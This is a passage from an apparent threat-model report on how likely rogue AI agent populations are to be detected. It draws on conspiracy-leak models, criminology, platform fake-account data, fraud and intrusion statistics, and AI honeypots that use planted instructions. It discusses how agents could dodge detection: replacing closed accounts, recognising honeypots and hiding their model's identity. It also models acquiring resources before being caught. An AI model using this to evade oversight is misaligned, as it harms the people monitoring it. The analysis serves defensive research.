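A secret that has to last a century can therefore be shared by at most 125 people or at most two, depending on which scandal the leak rate comes from. The paper's best-known claim, that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, depends on the same choice. A group of 1,000 would have an even chance of keeping its secret for 170 years at the lowest rate and for about three years at the highest.

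### Errors in the formula

Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the paper mishandled groups that change in size. Grimes had multiplied the time elapsed by the current value of F, as if the group had always been its current size. In one of his examples, 5,000 people share a secret and half of those remaining disappear every 10 years. The calculated chance that the secret has come out rises to 12 per cent after 14 years and then falls, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again.

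Grimes agreed the same day. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) instead adds up F over the years. The hazard of a growing rogue population has to be added up in much the same way. In the example, the chance of exposure then rises to about 30 per cent and stays there. The journal's editor noted that the error had understated the risk and that the main results used groups of constant size.

A smaller problem is that the formula uses F as a rate, although F is a probability and can't be more than 1. As a result, exposure takes at least three years to become 95 per cent likely, however large the group. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reused the lowest leak rate but counted in weeks, and calculated that exposure would take 45 weeks for 886,640 drug company employees. Counting in years would have given three years. Using uN as the hazard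 removes the discrepancy, which is negligible for groups of a few thousand.

### Do conspiracies tend to fail?

The data are a more serious weakness than the algebra. In the thread that nmrqip began, the economist Richard Tol judged three observations too few to support any conclusion. All three are also secrets that came out. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, published in the philosophy journal *Episteme*, that nobody can work out how often conspiracies fail without knowing how many are still secret.

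This bias could be large. Suppose 100 secret groups have 1,000 members each, and each member has a 4-in-a-million chance of leaking per year. After 10 years, about four of the groups will have been exposed, after an average of five years. A researcher who knew only about those four and used Grimes's method would estimate the chance at 149 in a million per year, about 37 times the true rate.

Grimes accepted that using exposed cases might make u too high, but thought his generous estimates of group size more than offset this. For PRISM he counted the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 of them knew, u would be 30 times higher. The two errors have opposite effects on u, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

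Hagen also objects to the sizes Grimes assumes for imaginary conspiracies. For the Moon landing, Grimes counts all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965, but Hagen suggests that perhaps a few hundred could have revealed a hoax. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, which comes from PRISM, 300 people would have only a 6 per cent chance of exposure in 50 years. But the same correction ought to apply to PRISM. Assuming that 1,000 people knew about PRISM raises the leak rate and gives the 300 hoaxers an 84 per cent chance of exposure. Hagen's objection therefore gives less reason to think a hoax could stay secret than the 6 per cent figure suggests, but it does show that the estimates are too sensitive to these head counts to be relied on heavily.

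Leaks often change nothing. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed parts of what was going on. Few people paid attention until Snowden produced documents. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals for decades. A group of African-American professionals sent two national newspapers an editorial condemning the study, but nothing happened. In the terms used for rogue agents, the traces were public and several people had raised alerts, but recognition came only in 1972. The leak rate Grimes estimated therefore covers only leaks that people believed and acted on.

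Hagen is less convincing when he treats Tuskegee as simple proof that the analysis is invalid. He dates the secret from 1932, when the deception began, rather than 1947, when penicillin had become a known cure. The secret then lasted 40 years, and its leak rate falls to 2.6 per million, a small change compared with the sixtyfold gap between the FBI case and the others. Even at Grimes's original rate, 6,700 people would have about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so the case fits the model well enough, though it is harder to reconcile with the claim that such secrets fail "quickly".

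Hagen accepts that, all else being equal, a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed. Grimes assumes this too, so neither of them tests it. A proper test would require data on how many risks people took, including the ones they got away with, and criminologists have such data.

### Arrests and convictions over a criminal career

The Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development has followed 411 London boys since 1961, when they were about eight. Researchers repeatedly asked them which crimes they had committed and searched criminal records for their convictions. *Childhood predictors of successful self-reported delinquents* (Farrington, Bergstrøm and Jolliffe, 2023) compares the admitted crimes with the convictions for burglary, theft of vehicles, theft from vehicles, shoplifting and vandalism. Between the ages of 10 and 18, the boys admitted 4,736 of these crimes and received 209 convictions.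 After adjusting for a few missing interviews, that is 23.9 crimes per conviction.

If p is treated as a constant, it is therefore about 0.042 at the stage of conviction, after a victim has reported the crime and a court has dealt with it. The table compares the share of boys convicted of at least one of these crimes with the share that 1 − (1 − p)^n predicts. The predictions are ranges because each row covers boys with different numbers of crimes.

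| Crimes admitted | Boys | Share convicted | Share predicted with p = 0.042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 141 | 6% | 0% |
| 1–3 | 75 | 13% | 4–12% |
| 4–9 | 66 | 23% | 16–32% |
| 10–29 | 56 | 32% | 35–71% |
| 30 or more | 49 | 73% | 72% or more |

Risk clearly accumulates, because the share convicted rises more than fivefold from the boys who admitted one to three crimes to those who admitted 30 or more. But it rises more slowly than a constant p predicts. Boys who admitted only a few crimes were convicted slightly more often than expected, and those who admitted 10 to 29 were convicted less often. The most active boys averaged at least 47 crimes each. A constant p would give a typical boy in this group about an 87 per cent chance of conviction, but more than a quarter of the group had no conviction.

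Poor reporting explains some of the mismatch at the top of the table. Eight boys who denied everything had convictions, and Farrington and colleagues judged that five of them had forgotten or hidden their crimes. The Pittsburgh Youth Study shows a larger departure from a constant p. Theobald, Farrington and colleagues (2014) found 22 self-reported offences per conviction among 506 boys in that study, in *Scaling Up From Convictions to Self-Reported Offending*. A constant p of one in 22 would give boys with one to four offences at most a 17 per cent chance of conviction, but Farrington and colleagues report that 38 per cent had one. For boys with 23 or more offences, the constant p predicts that at least 66 per cent would have a conviction, and just over 72 per cent did.

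### Why one p does not fit

The risk of conviction varies greatly between crimes. The London boys committed 9.3 burglaries per conviction for burglary, but 86.4 acts of shoplifting per conviction for shoplifting. At those rates, ten burglaries would carry a 68 per cent chance of conviction, and ten acts of shoplifting only 11 per cent. A boy who committed many crimes may have committed mostly the less risky kind.

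Offenders also differ in how likely they are to be convicted. Farrington and colleagues found that boys were more likely to avoid conviction if they did well at school, took few risks, had parents without convictions and lived in unbroken families, even after allowing for the number and seriousness of their crimes. Skill may explain some of this, but so may leniency, since a policeman might send one boy home to respectable parents but charge another.

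Farrington and colleagues describe a survey of over 11,000 American prisoners that gives more direct evidence of skill. One group, the "high-rate winners", reported committing crimes more often than most of the others but were seldom arrested. They tended to plan more carefully and were less likely to use heroin. However, the survey covered only prisoners, so it would have missed the most skilful offenders. Lammers, Bernasco and Elffers (2012), in *How Long Do Offenders Escape Arrest?*, dealt with this problem by using DNA traces, which can connect several crimes to one person even if the police have never identified him.

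Researchers have tried and failed to fit whole criminal careers with a single rate. MacLeod and Farrington, in *Testing Criminal Career Theories in British and American Longitudinal Studies*, describe a 1987 analysis of the London convictions in which models that treated all offenders alike didn't fit, but a model with two groups did. In that model, 43 per cent of offenders were "frequents", with 1.14 convictions a year, and the rest were "occasionals", with 0.41. The frequents were also less likely to give up crime after a conviction.

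Such differences between offenders can make each detection seem to raise the chance of the next. In an earlier model of the same boys, 28 per cent of first offenders had an 87 per cent chance of another conviction after each one, and the rest had a 57 per cent chance. The average chance of a further conviction rises from 65 per cent after the first to 80 per cent after the sixth, although no individual's chance changes, because the less persistent offenders drop out. This is the reverse of the frailty effect, because the sample consists of people who have been convicted rather than people who have escaped detection.

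Police attention also makes later arrests more likely. Liberman, Kirk and Kim (2014), in *Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests*, matched 43 young people in Chicago who had just been arrested for the first time with 126 similar ones who hadn't been arrested. A first arrest increased later offending, but it increased later arrests substantially more, and the two effects were largely separate. Beardslee, Miltimore and colleagues, in *Under the Radar or Under Arrest*, followed 532 arrested boys and 99 who had done similar things without being caught. Over the next six months, the arrested boys were more likely to be arrested again, even after the researchers accounted for the offending the boys reported. The boys treated most leniently had reduced their offending.

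So p rises after a first detection, as it does when defenders learn from a discovery. An average over all convictions, like the 0.042 for the London boys, therefore probably overstates the risk for someone the police have never caught. That would help explain why some active boys had no convictions. It would also matter for a rogue population, because detection rates measured on known offenders are likely too high for unknown ones.

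In *Is Small Beautiful?*, Bouchard and Ouellet (2011) examined how long 112 imprisoned drug dealers had lasted before arrest. The size of a dealer's organisation made no difference, and dealers with larger core networks of criminal contacts lasted longer. If each dealer's hazard of arrest doesn't depend on the organisation's size, the hazard that somebody in it will be arrested grows in proportion to its size. The sample is small and includes nobody who escaped prison, but the result lends some support to an s of about 1 in the model where total hazard grows as N^s.

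### Estimating the number of offenders nobody has caught

Self-reports depend on people being willing to talk about their crimes. Capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals, estimates the size of a hidden population from how many of its members turn up more than once. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches another 100 and finds marks on 20. The first catch was therefore about a fifth of the fish in the pond, so the pond must hold around 500.

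Police records can serve the same purpose, because an arrest is a capture and a second arrest is a recapture. Suppose that in one year the police arrest 200 burglars once and 20 burglars twice. If arrests happen at random and every burglar has the same average number of arrests per year, λ, then the number arrested twice divided by the number arrested once is λ/2. This ratio is 0.1, so λ is 0.2. The number arrested once divided by the number never arrested is λ, so 1,000 burglars have escaped arrest and the police have caught about 18 per cent of the total.

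The reasoning also applies to individual offenders. Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen (2003) give the example of an apprehended offender who had a 25 per cent chance of being apprehended at least once. For every apprehended offender like this one, there should be three others whom the police have missed.

Bouchard and Tremblay (2005), in *Risks of Arrest Across Drug Markets*, applied the method to 35,297 drug-related arrests in Quebec from 1997 to 1999. Dealers were much more likely to be arrested than users, and the gap was wider for more harmful drugs. But crack and heroin dealers faced a lower risk than dealers in cocaine or marijuana, which had larger markets. The danger of an activity therefore does not reliably predict its p. Charette and van Koppen (2016), in *A capture-recapture model to estimate the effects of extra-legal disparities*, used the method to study how factors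 outside the law affect who avoids punishment.

These estimates depend on the assumption that everyone faces the same steady risk. Suppose there are 2,000 burglars, of whom half average 0.4 arrests a year and half average 0.02. Nearly all the arrests come from the first half, and the method gives a total of about 1,120. It misses most of the hard-to-catch burglars, whom an investigator would most like to count.

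Police attention after a first arrest also biases the estimate of uncaught burglars downward. If it changed the 200 single and 20 double arrests in the earlier example to 180 and 40, the estimate would fall from 1,000 to about 400, even though the number of burglars at large was the same. Prison biases the estimate upward, because imprisoned burglars can't be arrested again.

Later work tries to relax the assumption. *Capture recapture to estimate criminal populations*, which uses Dutch police records of domestic violence, lets the average number of police contacts vary with recorded characteristics of the offender, but this helps only with differences the police have written down. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, combined three sources of data, including police reports, to estimate how many Dutch businesses suffered ransomware attacks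 between 2019 and 2023. They estimated hidden attacks instead of hidden attackers, which may be more practical when nobody knows who the attackers are.

### From people to copies of a model

People give away secrets because they feel guilty, quarrel with colleagues or want to impress someone. Copies of an AI model may do none of these things, in which case adding more copies would not make such leaks more likely. But if the model has some tendency to reveal what it is doing, every copy probably has it. Grimes's formula treats each member as a separate chance of a leak, whereas a population of copies is closer to the earlier example of agents that all use one tool. His leak rate also includes accidents, and that part applies better to AI copies, although they may all have the same accidents.

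An AI population that recruits people also risks being exposed by them. If 500 people knew what they were working for, the chance of a leak over two years would be 0.4 per cent at Grimes's lowest rate and 21 per cent at his highest. His cases involve government staff with careers to lose, so hired strangers might well talk sooner. But a freelancer who thinks she is collecting a parcel for a translation business has no secret to reveal.

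The differences between offenders that flatten the London curve may be smaller within a population of copies. A constant p would then describe the copies better than it describes the London boys, although p could still vary widely from one population to another. Agents are also unlikely to grow out of crime. The share of the London sample who admitted any of the five crimes fell from 64 per cent at ages 10–18 to 11 per cent at the adult ages studied, but an agent has to keep paying for hosting for as long as it runs.

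Police can give a boy extra attention after an arrest because they know his name and face. A rogue agent that loses one account can open another, so p would rise after a discovery only as far as defenders could connect the new account to the old one.

Capture-recapture has the same difficulty, because it needs a mark that investigators can recognise twice, such as, perhaps, a payment card. Suppose an email platform finds 60 suspicious cards, a hosting company finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. If the two searches are independent, there are about 60 × 50/10, or 300, such cards. But if both companies bought their filters from the same supplier, they would tend to find the same cards. An overlap of 30 would cut the estimate to 100, and the companies might conclude that they had found most of the cards when they had found only those their shared filter could detect.

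## Measured detection rates for accounts, payments, intrusions and human contacts

Platforms, banks and security companies publish many figures on the fraud and hacking they catch, but calculating the detection rate p also requires the number of attempts that nobody noticed. If a platform removes a million fake accounts, p is 0.5 if people created two million and 0.01 if they created a hundred million. Criminologists estimate undetected crime by asking offenders about it or by capture-recapture. Online, the nearest equivalent is for testers to make the attempts themselves, so that they know the total.

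### Fake accounts that platforms count

Meta (2026) wrote in evidence to the UK Parliament that it took action against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Its automated systems found 99.9 per cent of them before any user reported them.

The percentage covers only the accounts that Meta found, so it does not mean that p is 0.999. If a filter catches 999 fake accounts out of a million and users report one more, the filter has found 99.9 per cent of the known fakes but only 0.1 per cent of all fakes.

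The totals also vary widely from quarter to quarter. Meta's quarterly count was 1.4 billion at the end of 2024 and 687 million two quarters later. TikTok removed more than 147.7 million fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, according to Communicate Online's *TikTok removes 11.7 million violative videos across MENA in Q4 2025*, and took action on 86 million in the next quarter, according to Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report*. Fewer people may have tried to create fake accounts, or TikTok may have caught a smaller share of them. PPC Land reported that VAB, an advertising trade body, counted 3.5 billion Facebook bans in 2025 but treated the total only as a proxy for the harm done.

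Companies also differ in what they include in their counts of fake accounts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* leaves out the millions of sign-ups that its systems block each day, and it counts a personal profile made for a business or a pet as fake. LinkedIn's older figures include blocked sign-ups. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn stopped 11.9 million fake accounts at registration, restricted 4.4 million before any member reported them and restricted 127,000 after a report, according to Make Tech Easier. Blocked sign-ups made up 72 per cent of that total, so including them more than triples the count.

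Meta also estimates how many fake accounts remain on Facebook. Its *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the European Union's disinformation code, put them at about 4 per cent of daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 per cent in the fourth. Removals rose from 692 million to 1.1 billion over the same period. Since more fakes remained even as removals rose, people were probably creating more of them.

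Dividing the number of remaining fake accounts by the rate of removal gives an estimate of how long a fake account lasts. Suppose Facebook has 2 billion daily users, of which 5 per cent, or 100 million, are fake. If that number stays level while Meta removes 1.1 billion a quarter, the average fake lasts 100 million/1.1 billion of a quarter, or about eight days. But some accounts may last far longer than others. If 1.09 billion of the accounts removed each quarter last a few minutes and the other 10 million last two and a half years, the average is still about eight days. A rogue population's accounts could belong to either group. The estimate also leaves out unused fake accounts, because they are not part of the daily active total.

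Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the precision of its enforcement on Facebook in the first half of 2026 at about 91 per cent, so roughly one action in eleven was wrong. That figure covers every kind of rule, and the rate for fake accounts could be different. If it were the same, about 99 million of the accounts removed in a quarter with 1.1 billion removals would have broken no rule. A few months earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported that less than 0.1 per cent of content was wrongly removed. The two figures are compatible because the second is a share of everything people post, most of which breaks no rules.

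### Fake accounts that testers bought

Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, came much closer to measuring p. Working for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, they published 126 posts on seven platforms in autumn 2025 and paid commercial sellers to have fake accounts view, like, share and comment on them. They identified 30,011 accounts that delivered the orders and checked five weeks later which still existed.

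The table gives their results and the average market price of a fake account. The hazard column is a conversion that assumes a constant rate over the 35 days.

| Platform | Accounts removed in five weeks | Hazard per account per day | Price in euro cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 9.2% | 71.5 |
| X | 82% | 4.9% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 55% | 2.3% | 6.7 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 2.3% | 11.6 |
| Facebook | 39% | 1.4% | 8.6 |
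| Instagram | 22% | 0.7% | 0.8 |
| TikTok | 4% | 0.1% | 7.2 |

The seven platforms removed 50.4 per cent on average, compared with about 13 per cent in the 2024 test. The addition of Bluesky does not explain the rise, because the other six platforms also average about 50 per cent. TikTok removed only 4 per cent of these accounts while removing tens of millions of others a month, so a large removal count is a poor guide to p.

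On these figures, platforms would almost certainly close some of the accounts of a rogue population that had many. If it had 100 accounts and each faced a hazard of 2 per cent a day, it would have an 86 per cent chance of losing at least one on the first day. At TikTok's rate, the chance would be 11 per cent on the first day and 97 per cent within a month. It is unclear whether anyone would learn more from a closure than that the account was fake.

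The test gives some reason to doubt it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had opened 28 accounts to publish the posts. Two months after the experiment began, Bluesky had removed all four of the accounts on its platform and X had removed two of four. Both companies cited inauthentic behaviour, a label that would also fit an account run by a spammer or a rogue AI agent.

Closing an account may also leave its activity online. VKontakte removed 96 per cent of the accounts, but 70 per cent of the fake activity the researchers had bought there was still online after four weeks. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of the activity.

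The rates have two main limits as estimates of p. They leave out sign-up attempts that the platforms blocked, because the sellers' accounts had already survived sign-up. They also measure risk per account, not per interaction. The accounts delivered about 99,000 views, likes, shares and comments for the researchers, or roughly three each, but they were also promoting cryptocurrency scams and political posts for other people, so nobody knows how many acts each account performed before a platform removed it. An account that a rogue agent used only to receive email might attract far less attention.

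Differences between platforms would also make the average misleading over longer periods. If a population held equal numbers of accounts on all seven platforms and each platform's hazard stayed constant, it would lose 50 per cent of them in the first five weeks but only 33 per cent of the remainder in the next five. The loss rate would fall because of the frailty effect, as most of the surviving accounts would be on the lenient platforms.

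### What the price of a fake account reveals

Many platforms require new users to enter a code sent to a phone number, and a market for these verifications has developed. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers built to track the daily price of verification for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The price is typically less than 30 US cents, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). The University of Cambridge found that verification for use in the United States or Britain costs almost as little as in Russia.

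The price of a working account can put an upper limit on the share of sign-up attempts a platform blocks. Suppose each attempt costs a seller 2 cents and a working account sells for 8 cents. If the platform blocked more than three quarters of attempts, the seller would spend more than 8 cents per working account and lose money, so p at sign-up is probably below 0.75. The limit is loose, because a low p is compatible with any price, and it fails if blocked attempts cost the seller nothing.

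Prices are an even poorer guide to how likely a platform is to remove an account after sign-up. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take a high price as a sign that a platform works harder to keep fake accounts out, and VKontakte fits this well. But an account on X cost less than a fifth as much as one on TikTok, although X removed about twenty times the share of fake accounts. One reason may be that buyers who need an account for only an afternoon don't care whether it lasts five weeks.

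### Payments and false identities

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002 per cent of the value of all payments (EBA, 2025). That percentage compares recorded fraud with all payments, most of which are honest, so it cannot serve as p, the share of fraud that is detected. The published rate would be the same whether banks recorded half of all fraud (p = 0.5, with a true total of €8.4 billion) or a tenth of it (p = 0.1, with a true total of €42 billion).

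The figure of one euro in 50,000 going to recorded fraud is more useful as a base rate. Even a filter that caught all the fraud would flag about 50 honest euros for every euro of recorded fraud if it wrongly flagged one honest euro in a thousand. Payments by rogue AI agents would presumably be even rarer than fraud.

Much card fraud comes to light because a cardholder sees a payment they did not make, so p at the alert stage may be fairly high if a rogue population pays for a server with stolen card details. If it pays with money it has earned, no cardholder has a reason to complain, so an average over recorded fraud cannot represent both cases. The European report also found a growing problem with fraudsters who manipulate people into making payments themselves. The bank sees its customer approve the payment, so detection depends on whether the customer becomes suspicious and tells somebody.

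Covert tests can measure a detection rate because the testers know how many false identities they submitted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, applies for subsidised health insurance in the names of invented people. GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that the federal marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants for 2024. For 2025, GAO submitted 20 more and the marketplace approved 19, according to Healthcare Dive. Of these, 18 still had coverage in September.

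The marketplace therefore refused one of the 20 applicants at the start, and one more lost coverage later. GAO knows both the number of attempts and their outcomes, so the initial refusal rate is an estimate of p at the stage of an alert or refusal. The estimate is very imprecise, because one refusal in 20 would be consistent with any p between about 0.1 and 25 per cent if the applications were independent. GAO warns that its tests are illustrative and cannot be generalised to everyone who enrols.

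The applications were probably not independent either. GAO got similar results when it tested the marketplace between 2014 and 2016, which suggests a lasting gap in the checks. Twenty applications that exploit the same gap are closer to one trial than to twenty. They did not all face the same kind of check, though. Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) reported that some went directly through the government's website and others through an insurance broker.

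A hosting company might be stricter than the marketplace because it loses money on fake customers, or laxer because its customers expect a server within minutes. The marketplace's 5 per cent refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how often hosting companies would refuse fake customers. It also doesn't show how AI agents would do at identity checks, because experienced investigators created GAO's applicants.

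There is even less data on later stages of detection. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined ten cryptocurrency payments that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had made to sellers of fake activity, and could reliably trace only four to the seller's wallet. The other six passed through payment companies that mix many customers' money. The 40 per cent rate measures attribution only after investigators know that a payment is worth tracing. Because the sample was only ten payments, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

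The four successes revealed more than four payments, because once the investigators had identified a seller's wallet, they could estimate its total receipts over two years. These came to about $265,000 for one seller and $124,000 for another. The chance of tracing a payment was modest, but the linkage was high. If a rogue population received all its income at a single address, one traced payment could likewise let investigators estimate the total.

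### Intrusions that somebody noticed

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* covers the intrusions that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. In 52 per cent of cases, the victim's own staff or systems found the first evidence. An outsider told the victim in 34 per cent, and the attackers announced themselves in 14 per cent, usually because they wanted a ransom.

A rogue population that wanted to keep using a computer would have no reason to announce itself, so the relevant intrusions are those that the attackers did not announce. Victims were the first to notice 60 per cent of these, and outsiders 40 per cent. Counting only alarms inside the victim's organisation would therefore miss a large part of an intruder's risk of detection.

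Neither percentage can serve as p, because Mandiant's figures cover only break-ins that somebody noticed. If victims and outsiders both noticed twice as many, the split would stay the same. The share that victims noticed first rose from 43 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2025, which could mean that victims had become more watchful or outsiders less so. Capture-recapture could help if investigators recorded which break-ins victims and outsiders each discovered independently, but a record of who noticed first does not show how many both discovered.

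These figures don't show what share of intrusions raise an alert. Even when there is an alert, people can fail to recognise what it means. Mandiant warns that security teams often treat an alert about common malware as minor when it is the first sign of a serious attack. When one criminal group passed its access to another, the median time between the break-in and the second group's arrival was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. An analyst who ranks alerts by how serious they look would probably reach the malware alert too late.

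The report also warns that attackers increasingly use equipment that produces little monitoring data. An intruder on such equipment may face a p close to zero at the alert stage, while an intruder on a well-monitored laptop faces a high p, so an average of the two would be inaccurate for both.

### AI agents in honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy computer set up to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to it, so almost all activity on it is suspicious, and monitoring it avoids most of the false alarms that occur on an ordinary platform. Researchers have used honeypots to look for AI agents among the attackers.

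In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) ran decoys at ten internet addresses for Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities. They planted instructions in the text a visitor's program would read. An ordinary attack script ignores such instructions, but a language model may follow them. A human might follow them too, so the researchers also measured how quickly the visitor replied. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, much faster than a person can read and type.

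Over about three months to January 2025, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, eight of them from possible AI agents. At least one of the eight was probably a person, because the replies often took more than 10 seconds.

The researchers attributed about one attempt per million to an AI agent. This doesn't give p, the share of AI attacks that they recognised, because the number of agents they missed is unknown. If the planted instructions exposed half of all agents, about 16 had visited. If they exposed one in a hundred, about 800 had, and AI would still account for only one attempt in 10,000. The count is also nearly two years old, and AI agents and their use have changed greatly since.

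Agents have probably become harder to expose in this way, because developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and describes decoy services built to ask for something an agent would plausibly have to supply anyway. One offers what look like passwords for a set of electrical substations, but first requires the visitor to name the model it uses and to write a short record of each change. Different models write these records in recognisably different ways.

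The researchers tested the decoys with 15 models. Their method named the right model about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a random guess. In a separate experiment, it correctly identified which of four programs connected the model to its tools in 92 per cent of runs. When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, the names became useless, but each model's writing still provided evidence of which model it was.

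This is the best measured rate for any stage beyond the alert, but it is for identifying a model, which is narrower than attribution usually is, because thousands of people may be using the same model. The 90 per cent rate also applies only to an agent that has found the decoy and engaged with it, and whose model is one of the 15 that the researchers already had samples from. Identifying an unfamiliar model would need a different test.

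The other conditions could easily matter more than the method's accuracy. Suppose 1 per cent of the computers an agent attacks are decoys of this kind, the agent engages with half of those it meets, and the method then correctly identifies its model 90 per cent of the time. The chance of identification per intrusion is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.0045, and after 20 intrusions the cumulative chance is about 9 per cent. Making the method perfect would raise this only to about 10 per cent, while doubling the number of decoys would raise it to 16 or 17 per cent.

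Agents may also learn to avoid honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI hacking agent recognised common honeypots 19 per cent of the time without special instructions and 97 per cent with them. A single change of instructions could therefore act as a common cause, lowering the detection probability for every copy of an agent at once.

A test for rare events also needs a very low error rate. If a test mistook one ordinary attempt in 100,000 for an AI agent, Reworr and Volkov's eight million attempts would have produced about 80 false detections, ten times the total number of detections they reported. Even a correct detection shows only that software was making the decisions. Criminals and security testers use AI agents too, so the decoy's owner would still have to find out whether anyone was responsible for the agent.

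### Contacts with people

A contact with a person leads to detection only if the person suspects something, they tell somebody, and whoever they tell acts on it. The available figures mostly cover the last of these steps.

Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, about 13 million of them (8 per cent) after someone had reported them. Users were first to report only 0.1 per cent of the fake Facebook accounts that Meta acted on in the last quarter of that year, and 0.8 per cent of the fake accounts in LinkedIn's older figures. People may notice scam advertisements more often because scammers use them to ask for something, whereas most fake accounts are never used to contact people.

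None of these percentages shows how likely a person is to report a scam, because they also depend on how quickly the filters act. If a filter removes most advertisements within a minute, few people have time to complain, however alert they are. If the hazards are constant, the 92 per cent means only that the filter's hazard is about eleven and a half times the users' hazard. It doesn't show whether the two hazards are high or low.

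Each advertisement also reaches an unknown number of people. If 10,000 people see an advertisement and one reports it, the advertisement has been detected, but p per contact is 0.0001. A rogue agent that approached one freelancer at a time would face the per-contact rate, while one that sent the same offer to thousands of people would face a risk much closer to the per-advertisement rate.

Mandiant warns that automated filters help less when an attacker talks to people directly. Deceptive phone calls were the way in for 11 per cent of the intrusions it investigated in 2025, while the share that began with deceptive emails fell from 14 to 6 per cent. These figures leave out calls where the person became suspicious and hung up, so they can't show how good people are at noticing such calls.

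Platforms vary widely in how many reported fake accounts they remove. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts that remained after five weeks and checked them five days later. Facebook had removed nearly a quarter of those reported to it, the highest share of any platform, while X had removed 2.5 per cent and VKontakte 2 per cent. X and VKontakte had been the strictest platforms before the reports, so the accounts left on them were probably the hardest for their staff or filters to recognise.

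Democracy Reporting International, which monitors elections, had much more success. It identified 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates in five elections, and TikTok removed 78.9 per cent of them after its reports. Such impersonation is easy to check, and the reports came from professional monitors. An ordinary user who reports a vague suspicion about a stranger's account probably has a success rate closer to the lower figures.

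TikTok's response to the NATO centre's test suggests that the removal of fake activity may depend heavily on outside complaints. When the researchers sent the company a sample of their manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts but left it on the others. Linkage was low because TikTok did not use the sample to find the rest of the operation.

The cumulative probability of detection depends heavily on how often the recipient acts on reports. If one person in 20 reports a contact (an illustrative figure) and the recipient acts on 2 per cent of reports, p is 0.001 and 50 contacts carry a 5 per cent chance of detection. If the recipient acts on 79 per cent, p is about 0.04 and the chance is 87 per cent.

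To measure the share of recipients who report a message, a tester has to know how many people received it. An employer could do this by sending its staff simulated phishing emails and recording how many they report and how quickly. The results might not apply to people hired by a rogue agent, though. Employees can tell a security team and lose nothing by doing so, while a freelancer who has been paid as promised may see nothing to report and may want more work.

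### Which figures can serve as p

The table includes a rating of how well each figure estimates p. Ranges for the small samples are 95 per cent intervals that assume independent trials. Every figure except those from the honeypots describes human offenders or testers, and no figure measures how often anyone recognises that an AI agent has no responsible owner.

| Interaction | What was measured | Result | Stage | As an estimate of p |
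|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Working fake accounts removed | 4–96% in five weeks, or about 0.1–9% a day | Alert and closure | Usable per account, but not per act |
| Accounts | Known fakes found before a user report | 99.9% | Alert | Unusable |
| Accounts | Price of phone verification | Typically under 30 US cents | Alert at sign-up | Weak, an upper limit at best |
| Payments | False identities refused | 1 of 20 (0.1–25%) | Alert or refusal | Weak |
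| Payments | Recorded fraud as a share of all payments | 0.002% | Alert or later | Unusable |
| Payments | Known cryptocurrency payments traced to the seller | 4 of 10 (12–74%) | Attribution | Weak |
| Intrusions | Known intrusions that the victim noticed first | 52% | Alert | Unusable |
| Intrusions | Honeypot attempts attributed to AI agents | About 1 in a million | Recognition of an AI | Unusable |
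| Intrusions | Attacking model named correctly in a laboratory | About 90% | Part of attribution | Weak |
| Human contacts | Removed scam advertisements that a user reported first | 8% | Alert | Unusable |
| Human contacts | Reported accounts that the platform removed | 2–79% | Closure after a report | Weak, covers only the last step |

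## Experiments with AI agents that try to acquire resources

An agent's risk of detection depends on its skill as well as on how closely people are watching, because failed attempts leave traces too. An agent that needs five tries to rent a server gives sellers five chances to become suspicious instead of one.

### Success before detection

Suppose each attempt to acquire something ends in success with probability s, in detection with probability p, or in neither. (This s is unrelated to the exponent that described how hazard grows with population size.) After an attempt that ends in neither, the agent is back where it started and tries again. If x is the chance that success comes before detection, then x = s + (1 − s − p)x, and so:

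chance that success comes first = s/(s + p)

The probability of M acquisitions without a detection is [s/(s + p)]^M, because success has to come before detection M times in a row. The table uses p = 0.01 and illustrative values of s.

| s | Chance that success comes first | Chance of 50 acquisitions undetected | Average acquisitions before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 0.01% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 9% | 20 |
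| 0.4 | 98% | 29% | 40 |
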